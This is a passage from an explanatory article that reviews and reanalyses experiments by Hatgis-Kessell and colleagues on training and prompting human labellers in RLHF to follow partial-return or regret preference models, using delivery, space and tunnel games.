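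In this experiment, the practice pairs did not help identify who had learned the rule. Everyone in the partial return group matched the rule on the same number of the last six practice pairs, so their scores could not distinguish them. In the regret group, practice results had no detectable relation to later labels (a correlation of −0.14, p = 0.71), though with ten people, only a very strong correlation would be detected.

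### Labels that fit better and rewards that don't

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned reward functions from 473 labels per group, using the same method as in the display experiment. When the algorithm assumed the regret preference model, reward functions learned from the regret group's labels succeeded more often than those learned from the control group's.

When the algorithm assumed partial return, it often failed with labels from both the control group and the partial return group. The summary of results marks the effect of training as going in the wrong direction. The claim in the paper's conclusion that all the training interventions led to better reward functions is not true of this one.

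Learning did not improve, even though the labels had moved 22 points closer to the model that the algorithm assumed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness mentioned earlier, that labels based on partial return can fail to show whether moving is good or bad in itself. We can see this by adding the same constant, $c$, to each of the delivery game's rewards (−1 for a move on plain road, 50 for arriving and −50 for hitting a sheep) and checking its effect on three kinds of label.

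| Label | Lead of the preferred drive | Effect of a higher $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three moves with a coin, over three moves without | $(-2+3c)-(-3+3c)=1$ | None |
| Arriving in one move, over driving on for three | $(50+c)-(-3+3c)=53-2c$ | Label becomes less likely |
| Driving on for three moves, over hitting a sheep in one | $(-3+3c)-(-50+c)=47+2c$ | Label becomes more likely |

The constant $c$ cancels in the first row, so collecting more labels of that kind would not help determine it. But the constant can change the best policy. If $c$ is 2, a move on plain road earns +1, so the agent does best by avoiding the destination and driving forever.

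Only pairs in which the drives differ in length can prevent this, and the table shows that the two kinds of such pairs shift the learned reward for moving in opposite directions. A label that favours arriving is evidence that moving has a negative reward. A label that favours driving on over hitting a sheep could mean that hitting a sheep has a very negative reward, but also that moving has a positive one. An algorithm trained on many pairs with sheep and few with arrivals may therefore learn a reward for moving that is too high. This agrees with Knox and colleagues' original finding that partial return needs both pairs in which one drive ends early at the destination and pairs in which one ends early at a sheep.

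The training experiment had fewer pairs of the first kind than the display experiment, for which the researchers had picked pairs specifically to help partial return. For the training experiment they generated drives from random moves, because this is closer to how developers collect data. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one drive ended early. Most of these were probably collisions, since a van that moves at random seldom finds the destination.

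Knox and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022. In their first batch of labels, both drives in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. With that batch alone, partial return always produced policies worse than random driving, while regret always produced near-optimal ones. Adding a few hundred pairs with early endings was enough to fix the problem with partial return.

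Regret works without such help, and Knox and colleagues proved why. Only optimal drives have zero regret, so ranking drives by regret puts the best moves at the top, and any reward function that reproduces all the labels must have the same best moves. The proof assumes unlimited labels covering every possible pair, but it explains why random pairs were good enough for regret and not for partial return.

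### A test with 50 added pairs

To check this explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs to each group's data. In each pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. A computer labelled the added pairs by comparing partial returns under the true rewards.

With these pairs included, learning with partial return produced near-optimal policies more often for every group and every size of training set. Learning with regret gave about the same results as before. This suggests that the improvement with partial return didn't come merely from adding 50 error-free labels, which might help any algorithm, whatever the labels were about. If it had, learning with regret should have improved too, unless it was already doing as well as it could.

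The test makes it likely that missing pairs were part of the problem. But the published results only compare each group with and without the extra pairs. They don't show whether labellers trained on partial return do better than untrained ones once those pairs are included, which is what a developer would want to know. The added labels also relied on the true rewards, which a developer does not have, so in practice people would have to label these pairs. That should not be difficult, since nearly everyone would prefer a van that reaches its destination to one that doesn't.

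Another way to handle the constant is to treat an agent that has finished as standing still and earning exactly 0 at each later step. A drive that ends after one move then has two more steps, to which the constant can't be added. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that including such steps reduced the problem but did not remove it. Another common remedy is to make every episode the same length. The constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and can't change which policy is best, but this isn't an option when the goal of the task is to finish early.

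### Good rewards from the wrong labels

The partial return algorithm did learn well from one of the three groups, the people trained to follow regret. Their labels did not fit the preference model it assumes, yet it learned better from them than from labels that did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the explanation may lie in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, in which Knox and colleagues studied this mismatch. An algorithm that assumes partial return only needs numbers that add up, over a segment, to something that explains the labels, and nothing in the formula requires them to be rewards. If people judge by regret, those sums are regrets with the sign reversed, and the number for each move is

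$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

which is known as the optimal advantage.

An agent that mistakes these numbers for rewards still behaves optimally. The best total it can achieve from any state is 0, so it only has to pick the move with the highest number now. The mistake can speed up learning, because the agent is penalised for a wrong turn immediately instead of finding out many moves later that it has arrived late. In simulations, agents learned faster from these numbers than from the true rewards.

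The constant is a problem here too, because labels on equal-length segments don't show whether the best move in each state should have the number 0, 0.1 or −0.1. Numbers that are too high can produce the endless loops mentioned earlier, and numbers that are too low make the agent finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the move with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. They warn against concluding that partial return is safe to use, because a tendency to seek or avoid finishing can appear for arbitrary reasons.

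This account fits the pattern in the training experiment fairly well. The control group's labels already leaned towards regret and the partial return group's had moved away from it, which would explain why training in partial return made matters worse. But the argument has a serious gap. The simulations of the mismatch allowed a separate number for every move in every cell, whereas in the delivery game the algorithm could learn only one value for each feature, such as plain road, brick or a coin. The optimal advantage of a move on plain road is 0 if it leads towards the destination and −2 if it leads directly away, so a single value for plain road can't represent both.

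A different explanation might be that, as in the earlier example, an algorithm that assumes partial return values coins too little when people judge by regret. Coins in this game stay on the map after the van collects them, so an agent with the wrong constant can gain points by driving back and forth over one. Undervaluing coins reduces the gain from doing this. This is a guess, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the question to future work.

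### The lesson or the question

The training groups also answered a different question from the control group, which makes it hard to say what changed their labels. The control group said which path they preferred, while the trained groups said which path had the higher value of a quantity they had just learned to calculate. The lesson may have changed how people judge driving, or they may have judged driving as before and just calculated the quantity when asked. The low agreement in the partial return group makes the second explanation quite plausible.

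Giving the trained groups the neutral question would separate the effect of the lesson from that of the question wording. If their labels still followed the taught rule, the lesson would be the cause. The reverse test, giving untrained people the new question, is possible for the "score so far", which the control group had also learned about. It would make little sense for the "biggest possible final score", because people need the lesson to understand that phrase. A separate experiment, described later, changes only the question, but it uses everyday wording instead of these phrases.

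The distinction may not matter much to a developer who only wants usable labels, since the lesson and the question can be used together. It matters more if the same labellers will later answer a different question or give another kind of feedback. It also affects how much of the lesson is necessary. If most of the effect comes from the question, a developer could teach people what the term means and leave out the practice.

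The exclusions are another reason for caution.

| Group | People recruited | People excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19 | 9 |
| Partial return | 19 | 9 |
| Regret | 11 | 1 |

The rules resembled those in the display experiment, with a pass mark of 3.5 out of 6 on the survey. If people were equally likely to pass after each of the three lessons, a gap this large between the regret group and the other two would occur about 3% of the time.

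The control group therefore consists of the better half of its recruits, while the regret group consists of nearly everyone recruited to it. The regret lesson probably influenced who passed, because working out the biggest possible final score requires finding the best route from a given cell, and so understanding brick, roadblocks and sheep. If the lesson had no such influence, the uneven exclusions would make it look less effective than it was, since careless people would have stayed in the regret group and left the control group. Some people may also have found the longer lesson tedious and given up, leaving the more patient ones, and the exclusion counts would not show this.

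Better understanding of the game could then explain part of the 7-point improvement, without any change in the rule people used. The comparison between groups gives this idea some support. The regret group's labels fitted the regret model best, but they also fitted the partial return model about as well as the control group's did, or better, and people who knew the game better would show the same pattern. The partial return group's labels, however, fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did, which better knowledge of the points can't explain. So the lesson and question together clearly changed how people in the partial return group chose. They may have done the same in the regret group, or they may have helped people do what they were already trying to do.

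The lesson also costs money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour, and people who learned no rule took about half as long as those who did. At 50 labels each, that is 15 cents per label with training and 7.5 cents without. The difference would shrink if people labelled more pairs after a single lesson, provided they kept following the rule.

The need for an answer key is a bigger obstacle to this training than its cost. In the practice rounds, people had their sums corrected and were told which drive was better, which requires knowing what everything in the game is worth. The practice maps were different from the one people labelled later, but the points were the same. A developer who wants to discover an unknown reward function can't write such a lesson for their own task. They would have to teach the rule in a game with known points and hope that people apply it elsewhere.

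## Teaching in one task and labelling in another

Training is usable in practice only if people keep following the rule they learned in a game with known points when they move to a different task.

In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues said that teaching people in one task and having them label in another was important follow-up work. They later ran that experiment. Three groups of 10 people learned the delivery game, and two of the groups also learned a rule for choosing. All three then learned a space game with different points and labelled pairs of short flights.

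### From a van to a spaceship

| Delivery game | Points | Space game | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 50 | Earth | 50 |
| Sheep | −50 | Fatal hazard | −100 |
| Ordinary road | −1 | Ordinary space | −5 |
| Brick | −2 | Asteroid field | −15 |
| Coin | 1 | Gold nugget | 3 |
| Roadblock | −1 | Space junk | −1 |

Before they saw the spaceship, the trained groups took the same lessons as in the training experiment. Labelling began as soon as they had learned the new game.

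When the task changes, someone who follows partial return only has to add up different numbers, but someone who follows regret also has to find new best routes, because these depend on the points. Suppose the direct route crosses one cell of brick, and going around it takes two extra moves. The van loses 2 points by crossing and 3 by going around, so it should cross. With an asteroid field in place of the brick, the spaceship loses 15 points either way. If the obstacle is two cells deep, the van loses 4 points either way, but the spaceship loses 30 by crossing and only 20 by going around. A person who got used to driving over brick would therefore make serious mistakes in the spaceship task.

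Still, the change of task is small. Almost everything in one game has a counterpart in the other, and people learned the new point values as numbers just before they needed them. Labellers on a real task have preferences, but no list of point values for them. The experiment tests whether people still apply a rule when the numbers change. Training must achieve this to work in practice, but achieving it doesn't guarantee that the training will work.

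### One rule carried over

| Statistic | Control group | Group that learned to use the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

These figures are again for noiseless accuracy. The partial return lesson raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 22 points in the delivery game. The cross-entropy loss also improved (p < 0.01). For regret, the loss was slightly but not significantly higher in the trained group than in the control group.

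The trained groups probably answered the same questions as before, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe no change to them. If so, people in the partial return group were looking at a spaceship and saying which path had "the highest score so far". Their labels show that they could add up new numbers when asked, but not that the lesson gave them a lasting way of judging behaviour, which a developer would need for a task whose rewards nobody has written down.

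The paper gives two significance levels for the accuracy result on partial return. The main table gives p < 0.01, while the appendix gives p = 0.049 from Fisher's exact test. The paper doesn't list the number of labels in each group, but 480 for the control group and 496 for each trained group would produce exactly the four published percentages. With these numbers, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.94 for regret, which agrees with the appendix, but far less than 0.000001 for partial return. Getting 0.049 would require only about 25 labels per group, so that value is probably a mistake.

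Both published p-values were calculated as if labels from the same person were independent. The partial return result is large enough that its p-value would stay below 0.01 after correcting for this, even if lasting differences between people accounted for 20% of the variation in whether labels match.

### Fatigue, or too little room to improve

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game were too tired to apply the rule. Their evidence comes from a survey after labelling, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

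| Question | Partial return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at determining the quantity? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| How often did you agree with the rule? (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences are significant at p < 0.05. In the training experiment, where both lessons changed the labels, the groups did not differ significantly on focus or confidence. The agreement scores also make reluctance an unlikely explanation. People in the regret group thought their rule was right but were less sure they could apply it.

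The survey is better evidence for difficulty than for fatigue. An average of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so few people can have found it hard to focus. If regret is hard to work out in an unfamiliar game, we would expect lower confidence even from people who weren't tired. A developer would need to know which problem it was, because a break between the lesson and the labelling would help tired people but not people who can't find the best route. If fatigue was the cause, accuracy should also have fallen over the 50 pairs, which people saw in random order, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

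The labels give a little support to either version. The regret group's labels fitted both preference models slightly worse than the control group's did. Random slips would have this effect, whether they came from tiredness or difficult sums.

The other explanation, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention, is that people already lean towards regret without any lesson, so training could not move them much further. The 86.3% match for partial return does not rule this out, because regret is harder to judge. In the delivery game, people matched regret 75.8% of the time when the opportunity cost was on the screen and 75.4% of the time after a lesson in the same game. If that is about as well as people can do, the control group in the space game, at about 73%, was only 3 points short of the maximum.

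An experiment with 10 people per group can't detect a 3-point gain. If differences between people account for 5% of the variation, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the regret lesson is roughly −11 to +10 points. This range includes the 7-point gain from the training experiment, so there is no firm evidence that the lesson worked less well in the new game than in the old one. The paper's introduction describes the result as "no conformance" to regret in the new game, but the experiment found no measurable increase over a control group that already matched regret in nearly three-quarters of its labels.

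The small sample and the limited room for labels to change could therefore explain the result even if fatigue played no part. The survey suggests that people probably found regret harder to apply, but it doesn't show that this is why their labels didn't change.

### Training a quick judgement

The control groups did no calculations, yet their labels matched regret fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that following regret doesn't have to be laborious, and they propose training people to estimate it quickly instead of calculating it. They use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Their lesson trained System 2, and they have not yet tested one that trains System 1.

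Such a lesson might show people many pairs of paths for a few seconds each and, after each answer, tell them which path reflected better decisions, without any arithmetic. The game would still need known points, but this is not a problem if it is used only for teaching.

People who learn by intuition in one game may carry its habits into another. Someone who has learned by feel that brick is a minor obstacle may feel the same about asteroids, while someone who calculates will notice that the point values have changed. Practice in several games with different point values might prevent this, because the only habit that would work in all of them is to look for the better decision. But it would also lengthen the lesson, which might bring back any fatigue the quick method was meant to avoid.

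### Better rewards without better conformity

The regret lesson did not make labels match regret more often, but the labels led to better reward functions. An algorithm that assumed regret produced near-optimal policies more often with the regret group's labels than with the control group's. Learning with partial return also improved, as expected from the change in the labels.

Conformity is the extent to which a preference model, given the true rewards, predicts people's labels. In the four comparisons that involve a lesson, it was a poor guide to what the algorithm learned:

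| Labelling task | Rule taught | Change in accuracy | Learned rewards, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game | Partial return | +22 points | No better |
| Delivery game | Regret | +7 points | Better |
| Space game | Partial return | +26 points | Better |
| Space game | Regret | No change | Better |

In the delivery game, partial return did badly because the labels gave too little information about whether moving is good or bad in itself. It did better in the space game, perhaps because a larger error in the learned reward is needed there to mislead the agent. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points in both games, but an agent gains by wandering through ordinary cells forever if the learned reward for each move is more than 1 point too high in the delivery game, or more than 5 points too high in the space game. This explanation is a guess, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues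 do not discuss the difference.

The regret result needs a different explanation. One possibility is that accuracy and loss measure how many labels deviate from the model, while learning also depends on which ones do. For example, two sets of labels might each use half their pairs to test whether people avoid asteroids and half to test whether they avoid a wasteful detour for gold. In every pair, the better flight leads by one point, so the regret model gives it a 73% chance of being chosen.

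| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on asteroid pairs | 73% | 100% |
| Correct labels on gold pairs | 73% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Part of the loss due to people's inconsistency | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Part of the loss due to the model being wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

The two sets score equally well on both measures of conformity. But people with scattered errors choose each option exactly as often as the model predicts, so the algorithm can learn the right rewards from enough labels. When errors are concentrated, most labels on gold pairs favour the detour. The algorithm then wrongly learns that gold is worth the detour, and more labels of this kind would only reinforce the error.

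The last row is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's actual choice frequencies. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used the same quantity in their more optimistic result about wrong models of people. They studied people who demonstrate a task rather than compare clips, and proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

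Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ is the algorithm's estimate of them, and $c$ is a positive constant that is larger when behaviour gives more precise information about the rewards. The main condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. The bound only limits the error, so two groups with the same divergence can still lead to rewards of different quality. The published losses for the space game don't separate divergence from inconsistency.

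The kind of mismatch matters as well as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines algorithms that assume the wrong set of options for a person's choice. Some of these mistakes do more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the algorithm treats the person's answer as the worst possible one and learns nearly the opposite of what they want.

The regret lesson may have replaced concentrated errors with scattered ones. People who agreed with the rule but found it hard to apply might have stopped favouring gold and started making random mistakes. Accuracy would then stay the same while the learned rewards improved. No one has tested this, but it would be easy to compare the two groups' errors separately for pairs with gold, asteroids and junk.

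Chance explains the improvement at least as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again judged it from curves, without a significance test. All the points on a curve come from the same 10 people, so one unusually careful labeller could raise the whole curve. The cut-off for near-optimal driving adds to the uncertainty, because a policy that scores 0.91 counts as a success and one that scores 0.89 as a failure. Repeating the analysis while leaving out different people each time would show how much the advantage depends on any one of them.

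If the improvement is real, a developer who had judged the regret lesson by conformity alone would have rejected a lesson that worked. The failure of partial return in the delivery game shows that a lesson can also raise conformity a great deal without helping the algorithm. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes a similar problem one step later, called "objective mismatch", in which developers train a reward model to predict labels accurately although they want it to produce a good policy.

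Conformity can still show whether a lesson changed how people answer, but not whether the answers are good data. It can be calculated only in games like these, where the true rewards are known. On a real task, a developer would have to judge a lesson by the behaviour of the agent trained on the labels, and people would have to evaluate that behaviour without relying on the same labels.

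## Changing only the question

A developer can reword a question at no cost, without training people or knowing the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups the same introduction to the delivery game and the same pairs of drives, and changed only the question on the labelling screen. One new wording moved people's labels towards partial return, about half as far as the lesson had. The other was meant to move them towards regret and had no measurable effect. A follow-up experiment with chance events produced neither of the intended shifts, and may have produced an unintended one.

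### Picking the words by vote

| Group | Question on the screen | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" | None |
| Outcome question | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return |
| Decision question | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret |

The researchers chose the two new wordings by voting among themselves, without testing them on labellers. They proposed questions, the first author picked three for each target model, and everyone ranked those by how well they expected each to work. The decision question won with 80% and the outcome question with 60%.

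One of the losing candidates for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This is closer to the definition of partial return than the winning question is. If the task ends there, only the points collected so far count, not the van's final position, so the detour in the earlier coin example is better by one point. The winning question's phrase "immediate outcomes" is less clear. One van has picked up a coin, but the other has already come much closer to its destination, which could also be called an immediate outcome, so a labeller could reasonably choose either.

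Researchers were steering labellers with instructions long before this experiment. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues in effect asked their contractors to compare clips by partial return. They told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw. For Atari games, the instructions added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left.

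Christiano and colleagues even told contractors how to weigh distances over time. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a dot, contractors were to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance over one that was near for a while and far for a while. That ranking follows from a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. An arm at distance 0 for half the clip and 2 for the other half has an average penalty of 2, while an arm that stays at distance 1 has a penalty of 1. The study had no comparison group with other instructions, so it can't show how much difference the wording made.

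### Who answered

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited people through Prolific to label 50 pairs each. They paid each person $3.75, half as much as in the training experiment, because nobody had to learn a rule. As before, they used a survey about the game to exclude people, and they removed anyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it.

| Group | People recruited | People excluded |
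|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 11 |
| Outcome question | 18 | 9 |
| Decision question | 22 | 13 |

Each group had nine people instead of the planned ten. The researchers couldn't find a tenth person for the decision question who passed, and they stopped looking because the pool of available workers might have changed.

The exclusion rates are similar, so they are less of a problem for comparing the groups than in the training experiment. But 33 of 60 people is more than half, and the results describe only those who understood the game well. The rule about sheep also makes a confusing question harder to notice, because it removes the labels of anyone who picks a collision after misreading the question.

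### Half the effect of a lesson

| Statistic | Control group | Group with the matching question |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Measured by noiseless accuracy, the outcome question raised agreement with partial return by 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for the lesson. The two experiments are easier to compare than most because they built their pairs in the same way and treated their control groups identically, although the question experiment covered at most 450 pairs per group instead of 500. The comparison also helps separate the effect of the lesson from that of the new question people answered afterwards, which the training experiment did not do. A new question in everyday words, with no lesson about how to choose, produced roughly half the shift.

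The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published tests suggest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report p = 0.0157 for accuracy and p < 0.05 for cross-entropy loss. Recalculating the accuracy test from their percentages and dataset sizes gives a lower p-value, about 0.002. But these tests, like the earlier ones, don't adjust for differences between people. If such differences account for 5% of the variation, the p-value rises to about 0.1, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +22 points.

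The control group in this experiment differed from the one in the training experiment by only 1.1 points on each measure, although it consisted of different people. This suggests that groups of this size don't vary a great deal by chance, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single repetition.

The outcome question also didn't stop people from considering where the van ended up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plotted the labels against the change in the value of the van's position and found that a better final position still made people in all three groups more likely to choose a drive. After the lesson in partial return, this influence had largely disappeared. One would expect this pattern if many people counted getting closer to the destination as an immediate outcome.

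The effect may be smaller on real tasks. All three groups had driven around practice maps with the "score so far" on the screen and had read an explanation of it, so they had a fitting number in mind when they later saw the words "immediate outcomes". People who label clips of a robot have usually not seen any score. The groups had no similar preparation for the decision question, since nobody in this experiment learned about the "biggest possible final score". This difference may partly explain why one question worked and the other didn't.

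### Asking for what people already do

With the decision question, the share of labels that matched regret fell slightly, from 69.9% to 68.7%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.71). The paper's summary table marks this result as a non-significant trend in the hoped-for direction, even though the share fell. According to the appendix, regret did not predict this group's labels better than the control group's.

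The table is correct for cross-entropy loss, which was very slightly lower with the decision question (p = 0.685). Loss and accuracy can change in opposite directions because accuracy counts every label equally, while loss gives more weight to pairs in which one drive is much better. Under the logistic formula, a wrong label adds more to the loss than a right one, and the difference is exactly the number of points between the two drives. Suppose a group corrects one label on a pair that is three points apart and gets two more labels wrong on pairs that are one point apart. Its loss falls by $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, but it has one fewer correct label. Both changes in this experiment are too small to mean much.

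The decision question also had little room to improve results, because the control group was already at 70% and even the full lesson had brought people to only about 75%. An experiment with nine people per group can't detect a five-point gain. The plausible range for the effect, about −12 to +10 points, includes the 7 points that people gained from the lesson.

People also may not have learned anything new from the decision question. The control group's labels suggest that people who are asked "Which path do you prefer?" often judge the driving anyway.

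### Rewards improved for both questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned reward functions from 434 labels per group. An algorithm that assumed partial return produced near-optimal driving more often with labels from the outcome question than with the control labels. Likewise, an algorithm that assumed regret did so more often with labels from the decision question than with the control labels. As before, these comparisons come from reading curves, without a significance test.

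Both results are hard to explain by conformity. The lesson in partial return had moved labels twice as far towards the model but had not improved the learned rewards. The rewards improved with the decision question, even though it did not increase the share of labels that matched regret. Perhaps the questions reduced a few kinds of error that matter a lot for learning. But each curve depends on nine people, so one or two unusually consistent labellers could account for a group's better result. The improvement is reason enough to try a wording on more people, but too uncertain to rely on.

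### Tunnels

In the delivery game, an action always has the same result, so regret and change in expected return differ only in sign. To separate them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, picked at random, without a penalty for the trip. Entering is worthwhile far from the destination, because the van will probably come out closer, but not near it. On the map that people labelled, the two leftmost tunnels were worth entering and the two rightmost were not.

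The researchers illustrate the difference with a tunnel that has a sheep at one exit. Suppose a van is 10 moves from the destination, so its state has a value of 40. It can enter the tunnel, which has two equally likely exits. One is two moves from the destination and has a value of 48. At the other, the van hits the sheep and loses 50 points, and the game ends. Entering is worth $(48 - 50)/2 = -1$ on average, which is 41 points worse than driving on.

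| Segment | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the tunnel, comes out near the destination | 48 − 40 = +8 | 41 |
| Enters the tunnel, hits the sheep | −50 − 40 = −90 | 41 |
| Drives one move towards the destination | −1 + 41 − 40 = 0 | 0 |

People will almost certainly choose the lucky van over the careful one if they judge by change in expected return, and the careful van if they judge by regret. The opposite can happen on the left side of the map, where a van may enter a tunnel for good reasons and come out somewhere worse.

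Three groups of 10 people labelled drives on the new map. The control and decision questions stayed the same. The third group, whose target was change in expected return, saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers wanted people to consider both the points collected along the path and where the van ended up.

| Statistic | Control group | Group with the matching question |
|---|---|---|
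| Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Neither difference is significant, and the labels for regret moved in the wrong direction. Cross-entropy loss improved slightly for both targets, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.88 for change in expected return and 0.41 for regret). An algorithm that assumed change in expected return learned better rewards from the "start with" question's labels than from control labels. An algorithm that assumed regret did better with the decision question's labels than with control labels on large training sets, but no better or worse on small ones.

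The accuracy figures combine pairs where a van entered a tunnel with pairs where neither did. When neither van enters a tunnel, regret and change in expected return always agree, so we can't tell from the labels which one people followed. Random three-move drives may rarely enter tunnels, and an effect limited to those that do would barely change the combined figures. Looking at the tunnel pairs separately would be an easy way to check this.

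### A shift towards the wrong model

The "start with" question had one significant effect. Its labels were more likely under the regret model than the control group's labels were. The researchers had aimed the question at change in expected return, and they report this effect as unintended. The main text gives p < 0.05 and the appendix gives p < 0.01, which are compatible, but the second would be stronger evidence.

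The wording makes such a shift plausible. "To start with" can mean "as the first part of a longer trip". A labeller who reads it this way imagines driving on from the end of the path, and is willing to choose the van that came out next to the destination. The phrase can also suggest standing at the starting point and choosing what to do first. Nobody knows yet where the tunnel leads, so the labeller has to judge the gamble, as the regret model assumes. A third reader may take it to mean "for now" and look only at the points so far. Participants weren't asked how they had understood the question.

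Labels from the "start with" group fitted both preference models better than labels from either other group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had named this pattern as a sign that people knew the points better, not that they had adopted a new rule. By that standard, the tunnel experiment doesn't show that the question changed people's rule. A question can't teach anyone what a coin is worth, so this group most likely happened to contain more careful people.

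The significance test also has a problem. For each pair, it compares how likely the two groups' answers are under the model, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks. Pairs on which both groups gave the same answer should normally have no difference to rank. For change in expected return, the published statistic and p-value fit a test on about 118 pairs, which is a believable number of disagreements. For regret, the published statistic is so large that it implies more than 320 pairs, although both tests use the same answers from the same two groups.

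A probable cause is the scale of the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scale the rewards by whatever factor gives the lowest loss. If they choose this factor separately for each group, identical answers can receive different likelihoods, and hundreds of pairs on which the groups agreed would count as evidence that the groups differed. A larger best factor indicates that labels follow regret more consistently, so the effect may exist, but the p-value would greatly exaggerate the evidence for it.

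### Good luck still looks like good judgement

Psychologists have known for decades that people asked to judge a decision are still influenced by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them the outcomes, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome gave them no reason to change their rating. They still rated decisions more highly when the outcome was good.

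The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but larger studies have found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. In *Twin-2K-500*, a 2025 dataset of over 2,000 people's answers, participants read about a physician who goes ahead with a risky heart operation and rated the decision from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. In a later wave of the survey, the gap was slightly smaller, 1.64 against 1.04.

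Participants in that survey were told to evaluate the physician's decision, an instruction about as explicit as the decision question in the tunnel experiment. If people react to tunnels as they do to operations, some will rate a van's decision as good because the van came out in the right place. Their labels would then match regret less closely, even if they sincerely tried to answer the question.

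The bias may be weaker when people compare two drives on one screen. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that it shrinks, but doesn't vanish, when the same person judges both outcomes. Labelling differs slightly, because the two vans usually differ in their decisions as well as their luck.

A developer who wants people to ignore luck could change the clip instead of the question. If the clip stopped when the van entered the tunnel, people would still have to estimate how good the gamble is, but they couldn't judge it by its outcome. But the labels would then contain no information about which exits are better.

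### Testing a question before using it

A question can help when people are able to judge in more than one way and don't know which the developer wants. Adding up the points in a three-move drive is easy, and the outcome question gave people a reason to do it. But a question can't help them find the best route through brick and roadblocks, or work out the average result of entering a tunnel. People who struggle with these tasks need practice or a simpler display. This would explain why the only significant shift towards an intended target involved the statistic that is easiest to calculate.

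Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of behavioural research in which people interpreted identical questions differently, so a developer can't assume that all labellers will read a question the same way. If a question is ambiguous, some labellers might follow one rule and the rest another. An algorithm that assumes everyone follows the same rule would then learn a compromise that fits neither group.

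For these reasons, it makes sense to try several wordings in a game with known points before using one on a real task. A proper trial needs many more people than these experiments had. A developer would need about 86 people per group, each giving 50 labels, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%. This again assumes that 5% of the variation comes from differences between people. At $3.75 a person, and with as many exclusions as in the question experiment, two groups would cost about $1,400 before fees. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% would take about 26 people per group.

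The trial can be smaller if it uses pairs on which the preference models disagree. A drive that reaches the destination is better than one that hits a sheep by any statistic, so labels on such pairs don't help test the question's wording. If one path takes a detour for a coin, or gets through a tunnel by luck, each answer helps show which model the labeller is following. It would also be worth asking a few people to explain in their own words why they chose a path. Ten such conversations might have shown how labellers understood "to start with" before anyone collected 500 labels using that phrase.

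A question that passes such a trial may still not work elsewhere, because people bring beliefs about the agent to each new task. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a short path near a cliff. A labeller who thinks the trained agent would drive off the edge has good reason to prefer a longer route, even if an ideal driver could take the short one safely.

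## Telling labellers what the agent can do and what their answers are for

Labellers who disagree about the path near the cliff may weigh time against safety in the same way and differ only in how well they expect the trained agent to drive. Regret can't account for this difference because it compares every move with what a perfect driver could achieve. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the perfect driver with the one the labeller has in mind, and test whether a short video can change what the labeller expects. Treiman, Ho and Kool, at Washington University in St. Louis, varied whether people knew that their choices would train an AI.

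### The driver the labeller has in mind

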